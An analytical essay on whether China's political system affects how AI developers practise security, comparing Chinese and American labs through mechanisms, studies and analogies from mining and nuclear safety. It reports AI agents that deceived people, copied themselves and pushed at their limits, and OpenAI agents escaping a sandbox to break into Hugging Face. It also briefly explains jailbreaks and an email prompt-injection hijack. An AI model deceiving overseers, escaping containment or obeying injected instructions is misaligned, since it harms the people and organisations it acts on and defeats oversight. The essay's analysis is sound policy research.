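# Security of Chinese frontier AI models: does a state's political system change how AI developers practise security?

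## The claim, the countries compared and the terms

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. They learn from very large amounts of text, code and images, and can write, reason, program and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. As Chinese models have spread abroad, analysts have argued about how secure they are and why. Some attribute the main dangers to China's party-state, a system of government in which the Communist Party directs the state and can direct firms. Others argue that American developers have the same failures, and that the causes are commercial and technical.

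Remler makes the political argument most plainly in *Red Lines* (2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. He concedes that some dangers are "inherent to any sufficiently capable AI system" without adequate safeguards, but writes that the most significant ones are "products of the political system that builds, shapes, and deploys these systems." He means a party-state that tolerates no independent centre of power and treats AI as a tool of statecraft. He accepts that uncontrolled behaviour by autonomous systems may not be unique to China, and discusses it only where party rule or weak safeguards make it worse.

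Remler's list of risks includes the Chinese army's use of AI, censorship at home, influence campaigns abroad, the leverage China gains when foreign ministries build on its models, weak safeguards and exposed user data. China's political system explains several of these almost by definition. Chinese regulations, for example, order developers to align their models with "core socialist values", so censorship follows directly from the rules. The narrower, disputed question is whether a developer under party rule also does ordinary security work worse than it would under another form of government. Remler's method gives limited help with this question, because he wants to measure risk by what Chinese systems can do, not by how they compare with American ones. That suits a threat assessment, but identifying a cause requires a comparison.

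His critics object on different grounds. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues that what matters is "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, not who made the model. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, warns policymakers against sorting models into good and bad by country of origin, though he accepts that a Chinese model could carry a deliberate backdoor. He cites a July 2026 incident in which models from the American developer OpenAI escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff then used a Chinese model to analyse the attack. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* concludes that regulators should put all capable models through the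 same tests, wherever they come from.

Other writers look at how the models behave. In The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, Reuters journalists report finding, in a review of more than 200 documents, at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents (AI programs that use software tools to complete tasks) running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or pushed at the limits set for them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit, told them that these were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". A columnist makes a similar point in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), and adds a cause unrelated to the party, fierce competition in a country with nearly 1,000 large language models. But Mallen's remark is about how models behave, and models trained by similar methods may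 misbehave alike even if their developers guard them very differently.

The **political-system view** is that a state's form of government causes a substantial part of the difference in how developers practise security. The **common-causes view** is that security failures come mainly from causes found in every country, such as competition, haste, cost and immature technology.

### Difference, cause and primacy

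Much of the dispute runs together three claims of rising strength:

- *Difference*: Chinese and American developers practise security differently.
- *Cause*: the political system produces part of that difference.
- *Primacy*: the political system matters more than any other cause.

The political-system view requires that political systems cause a large enough share of the difference in security practice to matter. Remler's phrase "the most significant risks" comes close to claiming that they are the main cause. Someone who holds the common-causes view can fully accept that the difference exists, and even that political systems have a small effect on it.

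Showing that Chinese and other models differ in security does not show why they differ. In Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, researchers at the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, report that an old trick for getting past a chatbot's refusals still worked on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models after OpenAI had blocked it. If this holds for Chinese models in general, the cause could be a government that ranks political control above other kinds of safety. It could also be that many Chinese AI companies are new, or that they often publish models for anyone to run and alter, which makes the models especially hard to safeguard. All three factors are associated with Chinese models, so the gap alone cannot show which one caused it. The last two are confounders, meaning factors that vary with the supposed cause, here the political system, and could themselves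 produce the result.

Openness is also hard to sort, because developers probably publish their models both under pressure from the party and to win customers from better-known American rivals. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to "encourage open-source". If the party pushes developers towards open release, openness is one of the channels through which the political system acts, and an analyst who corrects for it removes part of the effect she is trying to measure. The correction is right if developers publish for commercial reasons.

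### The countries and their developers

On the American side the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to their strongest models and keep the models themselves. Remler singles out seven Chinese developers (his summary names an eighth, Baidu, in place of ByteDance). They differ a good deal in age and ownership:

| Developer | Founded | Ownership and origin | Main models |
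|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 1998 | Listed company; messaging and games | Hunyuan |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Listed company; online shopping and cloud computing | Qwen |
| ByteDance | 2012 | Privately held; social media, including TikTok | Doubao, Seed |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | Tsinghua University spin-off; listed in Hong Kong | GLM |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Start-up; listed in Hong Kong | MiniMax |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Tsinghua University spin-off; privately held | Kimi |
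| DeepSeek | 2023 | Research project of a hedge fund | DeepSeek |

Ties to the state vary too. Zhipu has the clearest ties. Remler reports that it earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises, and in January 2025 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. DeepSeek started inside a private fund, but Remler cites public evidence linking it to the Chinese military and says the company has not publicly responded. He thinks formal ownership matters little, because in China "any company can function as an instrument of state power". If he is right, all seven have much the same political exposure, so something else must explain any large differences in their security.

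Chinese developers also trail American ones. Remler puts the lag over the past two years at roughly three to twelve months. Chinese officials told a foreign diplomat in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind, according to Reuters journalists in The Straits Times. This gap can distort a comparison in either direction, because less capable models may resist attack less well but are also less able to break out of a test. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, has suggested that developers in China may need to advance further before they face the risks that worry American developers.

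### Open weights, jailbreaks and safeguards

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If a developer keeps them private, customers can use the model only through the developer's website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that anyone with enough computing power can use such a model for cyberattacks and other malign purposes. Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples, and Remler notes that this can cheaply remove even strong safeguards. American companies also publish some open-weight models, so the divide between open-weight and other models only partly matches the divide between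 Chinese and American ones.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway, for instance by wrapping it in a story. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent then follows them. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to send the stored passwords to an outside address. The user is usually the victim of a hijacking, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. Government testers measure both weaknesses as rates, such as the share of attacks that succeed. The two main testing bodies are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

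Refusals trained into the weights are only one layer of defence. System-level safeguards are the filters and monitors that a provider runs around a model. Programs may screen requests and check answers, and staff may close the accounts of people who keep trying to get prohibited answers. Somebody who downloads the weights does not get these safeguards, and a company that hosts the model may or may not add its own. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler reports that Microsoft's documentation leaves customers to evaluate the safety of models that the company hosts but does not sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones.

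The Hugging Face incident shows that this layer can block legitimate work. As Sherman recounts, the company's investigators first gave the attacker's commands to models hosted by other providers, whose safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. The investigators then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face ran on its own machines without such a layer. The layer can also make a comparison of countries unfair, because a tester who runs downloaded Chinese weights but reaches an American model through its developer's service may be comparing a model without filters to one with them.

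A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a developer trains or tests a model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models, but distilling a rival's model without permission is contentious.

### Five outcomes to measure

Security practice is what a developer does to protect its models, systems, secrets and users against misuse, attack and loss of control. Researchers cannot watch most of that work, but they can measure five of its results:

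1. *Resistance of the model to misuse and attack.* How often does it comply with harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak, and how often do hijackers succeed?
2. *Protection of weights and secrets.* Can outsiders or employees steal unreleased models, training methods or source code? Publishing a model's weights does not settle this, since the developer still has other things to guard.
3. *Protection of users' data.* Does the developer leave conversations exposed, and who can obtain them on request?
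4. *Containment of agents under test.* Do agents get out of the sandbox, and how soon does the developer notice?
5. *Disclosure.* What does the developer publish about its tests, weaknesses and accidents?

A developer can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another, and an argument that is sound for one may be useless for another. Sacks's point about servers, for example, largely settles the third outcome but has little bearing on the first. When an American firm runs a Chinese model on its own hardware, its users' data need not go to China, as Remler accepts, but a weakness to jailbreaks or hijacking is in the weights and remains wherever the model runs.

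Disclosure differs from the others because most of what outsiders know about thefts, leaks and escapes depends on it, so a country whose developers report little can look more secure than it is. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that outsiders don't know whether China has had incidents like the one at Hugging Face, since they "might not be publicly reported".

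### Safety, security and *anquan*

These outcomes cover both safety and security, which Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) separate by intent in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against deliberate attack. They use a message sent over a noisy line to show that accidents and attacks call for different protections, even when the damage looks identical. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver can recompute to see whether noise has corrupted anything. But an attacker who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against attack requires a code that depends on a secret key.

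Safety and security overlap. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car can cause a crash, so a security failure can become a safety failure. Agents that leave a sandbox are the hardest to classify. OpenAI's developers did not intend the break-in at Hugging Face, so for OpenAI it was a safety failure, but Hugging Face had to deal with it like any other intrusion. Security practice, as defined above, therefore includes guarding against loss of control as well as against human attackers.

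Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Carnegie Endowment (2024) researchers note that its meaning depends on context, so it is often unclear which kind of risk a Chinese text is about. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), wants Chinese engineers to adopt a separate word, *anbao* (安保), for security. Zhao illustrates the difference with the UK government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which was meant to stress national security and crime. The change is hard even to express in Chinese if a translator uses *anquan* in both names.

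In Chinese policy, *anquan* also covers political control. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the official English version as "AI safety and security". The China Media Project compared the pledge with standards that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of core socialist values at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Ten of the pledge's signatories helped draft them. A Chinese developer that reports passing *anquan* tests may therefore be reporting largely that its model gives approved answers on political topics such as Taiwan.

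*Anquan* means more than censorship. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines a framework that bodies under the same regulator published in September 2025. Besides content, the framework covers criminal misuse of open-weight models, help with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control, for which it proposes circuit breakers. Remler sees Chinese AI governance as an instrument of political control, and the binding rules to date mostly support his view. However, a circuit breaker for a runaway system has no obvious use in censorship. The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer expect content control to remain the top priority.

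### What "political system" could mean

Like *anquan*, "political system" can mean several things, so a claim about its effects cannot be tested until someone specifies which feature of the system is supposed to cause them. There are at least five candidates: whether rulers face competitive elections, whether courts are independent, whether the press is free, whether the ruling party controls firms, and whether particular laws bind developers.

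Remler relies mostly on party control, courts and laws. He argues that no Chinese company is legally or politically able to refuse the party, and that a developer cannot appeal to an independent court when officials ask for its users' data. The essay in War on the Rocks relies on one law, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies, including makers of open-weight models, to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work. The Reuters journalists' point is closer to one about press freedom. They observe that Chinese AI companies have faced less public scrutiny than American ones and have had fewer employees willing to speak out.

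These candidates can vary independently. A government can pass or repeal an intelligence law without changing how the country chooses its rulers, and some states that hold elections have weak courts. The candidates also matter for different outcomes. The lack of an independent court matters directly for users' data and a restricted press for disclosure, but neither has an obvious connection with whether a jailbreak works on a model. Parts of the same system may also have opposing effects on security. The Chinese state can demand a company's data, but it also requires developers to undergo an assessment before they offer a model to the public, which American federal law does not.

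## Arguments for and against an effect of the political system

If parts of one political system can affect security in opposite ways, each part needs its own argument explaining how it changes what developers do. Writing on AI and autocracy often states a conclusion without that explanation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, argues that the political systems in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape its rules and norms, and that these help determine whether the technology is safe. The paper also describes an effect of competition that could occur under any government. When rivals are close, firms in both the United States and China feel pressure to release models sooner, without prudent safety measures.

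Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, often contrasts how democracies and autocracies would use AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises a January 2026 essay in which he warns that autocracies could oppress their citizens with autonomous weapon swarms, mass surveillance and personalised propaganda. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his argument for helping the American government build weapons strange, since he concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most from such repression. His contrast has little bearing on security practice, because a government can oppress people with models that their developers guard well.

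### Exposure by outsiders

One argument for the political-system view starts from how failures come to light:

1. Developers fix security failures sooner when somebody exposes them.
2. A free press, independent courts and protected whistleblowers do most of the exposing.
3. One-party rule weakens all three.
4. So developers under one-party rule leave more failures unfixed.

This reasoning follows the economist Amartya Sen's work on famine. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. In China, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61, while the policies behind it went uncorrected for three years. Sen blames this failure to correct them on the lack of opposition parties, a free press and multiparty elections. India, which was in many ways doing worse economically,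 had its last famine in 1943, four years before independence. Sen argues that a government facing voters and critics has to act, and he extends this explanation to economic and social disasters in general.

The argument rests on a doubtful premise, that domestic institutions expose most security failures. Anyone abroad can test an open-weight model, and Chinese developers seem to respond to the results. Remler reports that the share of harmful biology questions that Tencent's Hunyuan models refused fell from 98 percent to 6 percent in later releases, and recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the fall. He takes this as a sign that Chinese developers patch their models to match published scores, but it also shows that outside scrutiny can influence firms under party rule. However, foreign testers can't see the theft of a training method or an agent's escape from a sandbox, so the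 argument still holds for such incidents.

Famine is also an unusually favourable case, as Sen partly concedes by calling it the easiest to analyse. Hunger is hard to hide, and governments know they can remedy it by restoring people's incomes so that they can buy food. Even a very good newspaper may miss an AI model's vulnerability to hijacking, and developers may not know how to fix it. The link between a free press and government action is disputed even for famine. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, objects that Sen relies partly on a priori assumptions about human motivation, and examines the Bihar famine of 1966–67, which occurred when India was already a democracy.

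Two episodes from September 2026 suggest that AI employees in America and China differ in how freely they can speak. Hanania's *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears about misaligned AI and explained why on Fox and CNN. In China, a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, published a widely read post about AI taking over his own work. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes him breaking off a passage about communism because he feared the censors. The post stayed online, and DeepSeek did not ask him to remove it. But Liu was criticising Anthropic and OpenAI and praising his employer, so his case doesn't show what would happen to someone who exposed a failure at DeepSeek. American employers have silenced staff too. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement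 agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report, which is consistent with Sen's argument.

### Bad news inside the hierarchy

Political scientists have long argued that autocrats are badly informed. Ronald Wintrobe, in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), called this the dictator's dilemma: the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he cannot know how much support he has. Applied to AI, the argument is that if officials control the careers and licences of those below them, subordinates expect punishment for bad news, and superiors have no other way of hearing it, then managers and officials will not learn of security failures in time to correct them.

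Autocrats have other sources of information, though, and some create them deliberately. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin modelled a ruler who needs journalists to monitor his bureaucrats but fears that they will also help his opponents (*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, 2009). In their model, rulers without oil wealth depend more on competent officials, so they have more reason to tolerate a freer press. Peter Lorentzen argued that Beijing lets reporters investigate local officials and tightens control when social tension rises (*China's Strategic Censorship*, 2014). Expert advisers can also inform leaders. In a study of China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, Singer, Elmgren and Guest describe scientists who had warned about catastrophic risks for years and may now be influencing the leadership's thinking (*How Some of China’s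 Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, 2025).

Hiding bad news is also common in democracies, especially where work is secret. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons and found that military organisations played down failures and so learned little from them. The argument that autocracy encourages concealment therefore applies most directly to what firms tell the state and the public. An engineer at DeepSeek who finds a flaw first reports it to a manager, as an engineer at OpenAI would, and it is unclear why party rule would make that report less honest unless the flaw is politically embarrassing.

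### Compelled cooperation

Remler's points about party control and the courts become an argument about security once one adds a premise about what the state gains:

1. The party-state can order a developer to help its intelligence services.
2. The developer can neither refuse nor appeal to an independent court.
3. The state gains more from access and hidden weaknesses than from secure products.
4. So developers under party rule protect their users and products less well.

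The added premise is much easier to defend for data than for models. Intelligence services can read a company's records without weakening its product, so they have little to lose by demanding access. But anyone who finds a weakness in a model can use it. Remler cites procurement records showing that the Chinese army is buying more systems built on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models, and a flaw left open for spying abroad would expose the army too. His precedent for deliberate backdoors is Huawei's network equipment, not an AI model. He also notes that Chinese organisations must report vulnerabilities to the authorities before disclosing them publicly. This gives intelligence officers a head start but does not stop the developer from fixing the flaw.

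Democratic governments also obtain private data, sometimes without compelling anyone to hand it over. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants Congress to close a loophole that lets American agencies buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. An American firm that is ordered to provide data can at least challenge the order in court.

### Testing for political content

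The fourth argument for weaker security under one-party rule is that work on political content may take staff away from other tests, so that developers check less thoroughly for jailbreaks, hijacking and escapes. Developers have few people to test models, and a Chinese developer may lose permission to offer a model that gives the wrong political answers.

China's official priorities are consistent with this argument. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in the internet regulator's magazine, which ChinaTalk reads as putting the regime's political security above everything else. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) similarly finds that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety ranks regime security above human wellbeing.

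Censorship and safety work need not compete. The methods that teach a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen also teach it to refuse questions about nerve agents, and a team that has built one filter can build another with less effort. Singer and colleagues report that institutes in China's safety network test both for outputs that harm the national image and for help with dangerous chemicals, though they add that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. Misdirected effort is also not unique to autocracies. Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen the problem in its own voluntary rules, where a rigid list can mean that 95 percent of compliance work goes to requirements that matter very little. The political system does influence which requirements developers face, and a fixed set of requirements takes up a larger share of a small developer's resources than of a large one's. Politics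 and scarcity may therefore do more harm together than either would alone.

### What a powerful state can do for security

One-party rule could also make developers more secure:

1. A one-party state can impose rules quickly and punish firms that break them.
2. It can keep technical secrets by controlling what employees tell outsiders.
3. It wants secure AI enough to use these powers for that purpose.
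4. So developers under one-party rule should be better protected than developers in a democracy.

Amodei describes American politics, by contrast, as slow. He writes that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The argument lacks evidence that the Chinese state wants to use its power in this way. Hanania notes that Beijing readily uses force against things it considers harmful, including video games, and asks why it isn't already trying to slow AI research. Singer and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the leadership's immediate priority has been economic growth. When they wrote in 2025, the new safety network mainly represented China abroad and had led to no binding requirements for frontier developers. Rules made quickly may also be bad, because regulators often lack the information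 to judge a new technology. Amodei gives this as a reason he opposed detailed legislation in 2023 and 2024, before the risks were clear.

Sen writes that admirers of authoritarian growth point to Singapore and China but leave out Botswana, a democracy with one of the best growth records in the world. Citing one swift Chinese crackdown as proof that strong states produce secure technology is selective in the same way. Secrecy also has drawbacks, since controls that keep a training method from foreign spies can also keep other developers from hearing about an accident they could learn from.

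### Lobbying and light rules in democracies

Democracy may also weaken security. Companies in democracies can lobby openly against rules, legislators worry about jobs and foreign rivals, and lightly regulated firms race one another and neglect security.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the lobbying back to at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg, with Facebook under scrutiny for the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, told senators that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. AI companies have since used fear of China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and looser regulation. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, calls these arguments "but China". She argues that most of the supposed Chinese advantages are irrelevant or misunderstood, and that "get ahead first" can become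 a permanent excuse for not regulating. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls a few unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

It is harder to show that democracy is to blame. A government that puts growth first can leave developers alone even without lobbying, as Beijing has largely done on frontier risks. Democratic publics can also press their governments to change policy. Amodei describes public alarm about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should" and proposes mandatory outside testing, with the government able to block dangerous releases. Karpf doubts that the industry should design its own supervision, and points out that Anthropic is currently leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

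If democratic institutions allow lobbying to weaken security rules, and weak rules lead to weak security, then the political system does affect how developers practise security. Lobbying is sometimes cited as evidence against such an effect, but it would change only which countries rank as more secure. The effects could even cancel out, so that Chinese and American developers look equally secure although politics influences both.

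### Competition, money and young firms

The common-causes view explains differences in security by shortages and competition, without reference to the political system. Security takes time, skilled people and computing power, and customers rarely see it. Developers who are short of these resources, or afraid of being overtaken, will therefore cut back on it. The shortages are more severe in China, so its developers may be less secure for ordinary business reasons.

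Qian's figures suggest how severe the shortages are. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese developers pay roughly one-eighth of what their American counterparts do. Computing power is scarcer still. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. Remler quotes Zhipu saying that it pushes "every chip to its limit" just to run its models for customers, which would leave little computing power for testing the models with repeated attacks. Developers in both countries also describe pressure to move quickly. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", and Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a commercial race to the bottom.

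These causes are partly political. Chinese developers are short of chips largely because of American export controls, which Anthropic defends on the ground that China is authoritarian. In one sense, China's political system causes the shortage, but it does so through a decision made in Washington, and a democracy under the same controls would run short too. The shortage is therefore not evidence of how party rule affects a developer's conduct. The Chinese state also supplies money, and according to Anthropic it has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors.

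A second difficulty is that competition is fierce in both countries, so it can explain why both have security failures but not why one has more. Staff, chips, the age of firms and open-weight release differ enough between the countries to produce a gap. Open release may be changing, since Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models private. If open release caused much of the weakness, the gap should narrow as they do so.

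### Accident theory

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, made the most general argument for the common-causes view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He began with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve, not that the valve had closed. The operators, misled about how much water remained, cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was small, but nobody had foreseen how they would combine.

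Perrow thought two properties made such accidents inevitable. In an *interactively complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds parts that can interact. Better management cannot fully solve the problem either, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control. The argument applied to AI is that large groups of agents with tools and network access have both properties, so some will cause accidents whatever the political system. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits this description, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

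The premise about coupling is the weaker of the two. Operators cannot simply switch off a reactor's heat, but an AI developer decides how many agents to run, whether they can reach the internet and when a person must approve the next step. These choices loosen the coupling but slow the work somewhat, and both competition and regulation can influence them. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described organisations, such as air traffic control, that run hazardous systems with very few failures by training constantly and letting junior staff raise an alarm.

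Perrow held that most accidents are not inevitable. They come from the failure of a single component or from a foreseeable chain of failures, and regulators, unions and insurers can make them less frequent. His theory thus implies that no political system will prevent every sandbox escape, but it does not settle whether escapes are more frequent under one system than another. It has almost no bearing on the security of users' data or on how often jailbreaks succeed.

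### What each mechanism predicts

The arguments that one-party rule weakens security and the common-causes arguments both imply that Chinese developers should do worse on most of the five outcomes. They differ most clearly on official access to users' data, because only compelled cooperation implies that a rich, experienced Chinese developer would be as exposed as a poor, young one. In the table, "weaker" and "stronger" compare Chinese developers with American ones, and a dash means that the mechanism implies nothing definite. The last row leaves out the two political mechanisms that favour China.

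| Mechanism | Resistance to misuse and attack | Weights and secrets | Users' data | Containment of agents | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Political system* | | | | | |
| Little exposure by outsiders | Weaker, less so if weights are open | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Bad news hidden from superiors | – | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Compelled cooperation | – | Weaker against own state | Weaker against own state | – | Weaker |
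| Political tests displace others | Weaker | – | – | Weaker | – |
| Powerful state sets rules and guards secrets | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger against thieves | Stronger | Weaker |
| Lobbying and light rules in democracies | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| *Common causes* | | | | | |
| Competition and haste | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Scarce staff and chips, young firms | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
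| Open-weight release | Weaker | – | Stronger if users host the model | – | – |
| Complexity and tight coupling | – | – | – | Accidents in both | – |
| **Same prediction from both views?** | **Yes: weaker** | **Theft: yes, weaker. State access: no** | **Leaks: yes, weaker. State access: no** | **Yes: weaker** | **Yes: weaker** |

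## Political systems and safety in mining, aviation, nuclear power and official statistics

The two views predict the same ranking of Chinese and American AI developers on most outcomes, and about ten leading developers are too few to tell the views apart statistically. Older industries provide decades of records on more firms and countries. As in AI, however, a political system may lead firms to work less safely or lead firms and officials to report less honestly, and published accident figures do not separate the two effects.

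### Politically connected firms in China

Chinese workplaces have been dangerous by international standards. In 2003, Chinese mines had 30 times as many deaths per ton of coal as South African ones, according to Dawn's *Chinese companies' political connections can be lethal for employees* (2015). In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) tested whether political protection makes Chinese firms more dangerous. They followed listed firms in mining, oil, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. Their sample covered 1,475 firm-years (one firm in one year) and 1,332 deaths. They classed a firm as connected if a top executive had been mayor or vice-mayor of its city, or had held a provincial or central government post of at least equal rank.

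Unconnected firms had 0.024 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, and connected firms had 0.084. Connected firms were larger and more often state-owned, so Fisman and Wang adjusted for size, profits, state ownership, industry, province and year. They then compared each firm before and after a connected executive arrived or left. After these adjustments, the death rate at connected firms was still two to three times as high.

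Connected firms seem to have escaped scrutiny until somebody died, which may explain their higher death rate. Among firms whose connections changed during the period, newspapers reported major safety violations in 4.6 percent of the deathless years without a connected executive and in none of those with one. That difference could be chance (p = 0.11), but in years with a death the rate was about 16 percent with or without a connected executive. The gap in death rates was smaller in provinces that made officials' promotion depend on meeting safety targets, so a one-party state can reduce the problem without changing its political system.

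However, firms don't form connections at random. A firm with dangerous work saves more by avoiding inspections and so has more reason to hire a former mayor, so the danger could explain both the hiring and the deaths. Comparing each firm with itself reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a firm might hire the mayor just as it expands into riskier work. The estimate has also changed since Fisman and Wang's 2013 draft, which put the gap at five times. Under-reporting is a smaller worry because, if connected firms are better at hiding deaths, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

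The study is limited as evidence for the political-system view mainly because every firm in its sample operates under the same party. It measures the effects of political protection, not whether autocracies have more of it. *Flexing Muscle* (Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, 2005) found a similar pattern at 63 privately operated nuclear reactors in the United States, where owners who spent more on politics complied less with safety rules, yet the regulator monitored them less.

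### Detecting concealment from death ceilings

Officials can hide deaths as well as firms. In 2004 the Chinese government began giving each province "death ceilings" for several categories of accident, and exceeding a ceiling could hold up officials' promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, used the ceilings to look for concealment without knowing how many people had really died. The reasoning has four steps:

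1. For each province, year and category, divide the reported deaths by the ceiling. A province that reports 196 deaths under a ceiling of 200 gets 0.98.
2. Count how often each ratio occurs.
3. Consider what honest figures would look like. Officials cannot control accidents finely enough to make 196 deaths much likelier than 204, so the counts should change smoothly around 1.
4. Compare the counts just below 1 with those just above it. If far more provinces fall just below, some of them have probably left deaths out to stay under the ceiling.

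Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, which they call only "suggestive of manipulation". Officials close to the ceiling in December could also have shut mines until January, which would have prevented deaths and produced some of the same pattern. The method doesn't give the total number of hidden deaths, and it can't detect a province that halves all its figures, since that leaves no break at the ceiling.

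Reported deaths fell further in provinces that set safety incentives for municipal officials as well. These incentives reward officials for preventing deaths but also for hiding them, so both may have contributed to the fall. Coal mining gives some reason to think much of the improvement was real. Official figures show nearly 7,000 deaths in Chinese coal mines in 2002 and 225 in 2020, while output more than doubled. Officials could hardly have hidden that many deaths, particularly as explosions that kill dozens of miners are hard to keep quiet. China's form of government did not change in those years, so it cannot explain the improvement.

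The law also affected whether firms reported deaths. Before 2008, Chinese firms faced only modest penalties for failing to report them. When stricter rules took effect that year, Fisman and Wang found that the share of firms reporting at least one death rose eightfold. Anyone using the raw figures to measure safety would have concluded that Chinese workplaces had suddenly become far more dangerous.

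People in democracies also manipulate figures that are close to a target. Thomas Dee and colleagues found that New York teachers had raised exam scores that fell just short of important pass marks (*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, 2019). The death-ceiling study therefore shows what happens when officials report on their own performance and their careers depend on the result. This arrangement is common in China's party-state but also exists elsewhere.

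### Economic growth measured by night-time lights

A comparison between political systems needs a measure that governments cannot alter. For economic growth, satellites provide one. Richer places use more light at night, and no statistics office can edit what a satellite records. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the two kinds of data for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. In simplified form, he estimated this equation:

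ln(GDP) = β · ln(light) + γ · autocracy + θ · (ln(light) × autocracy) + country and year effects

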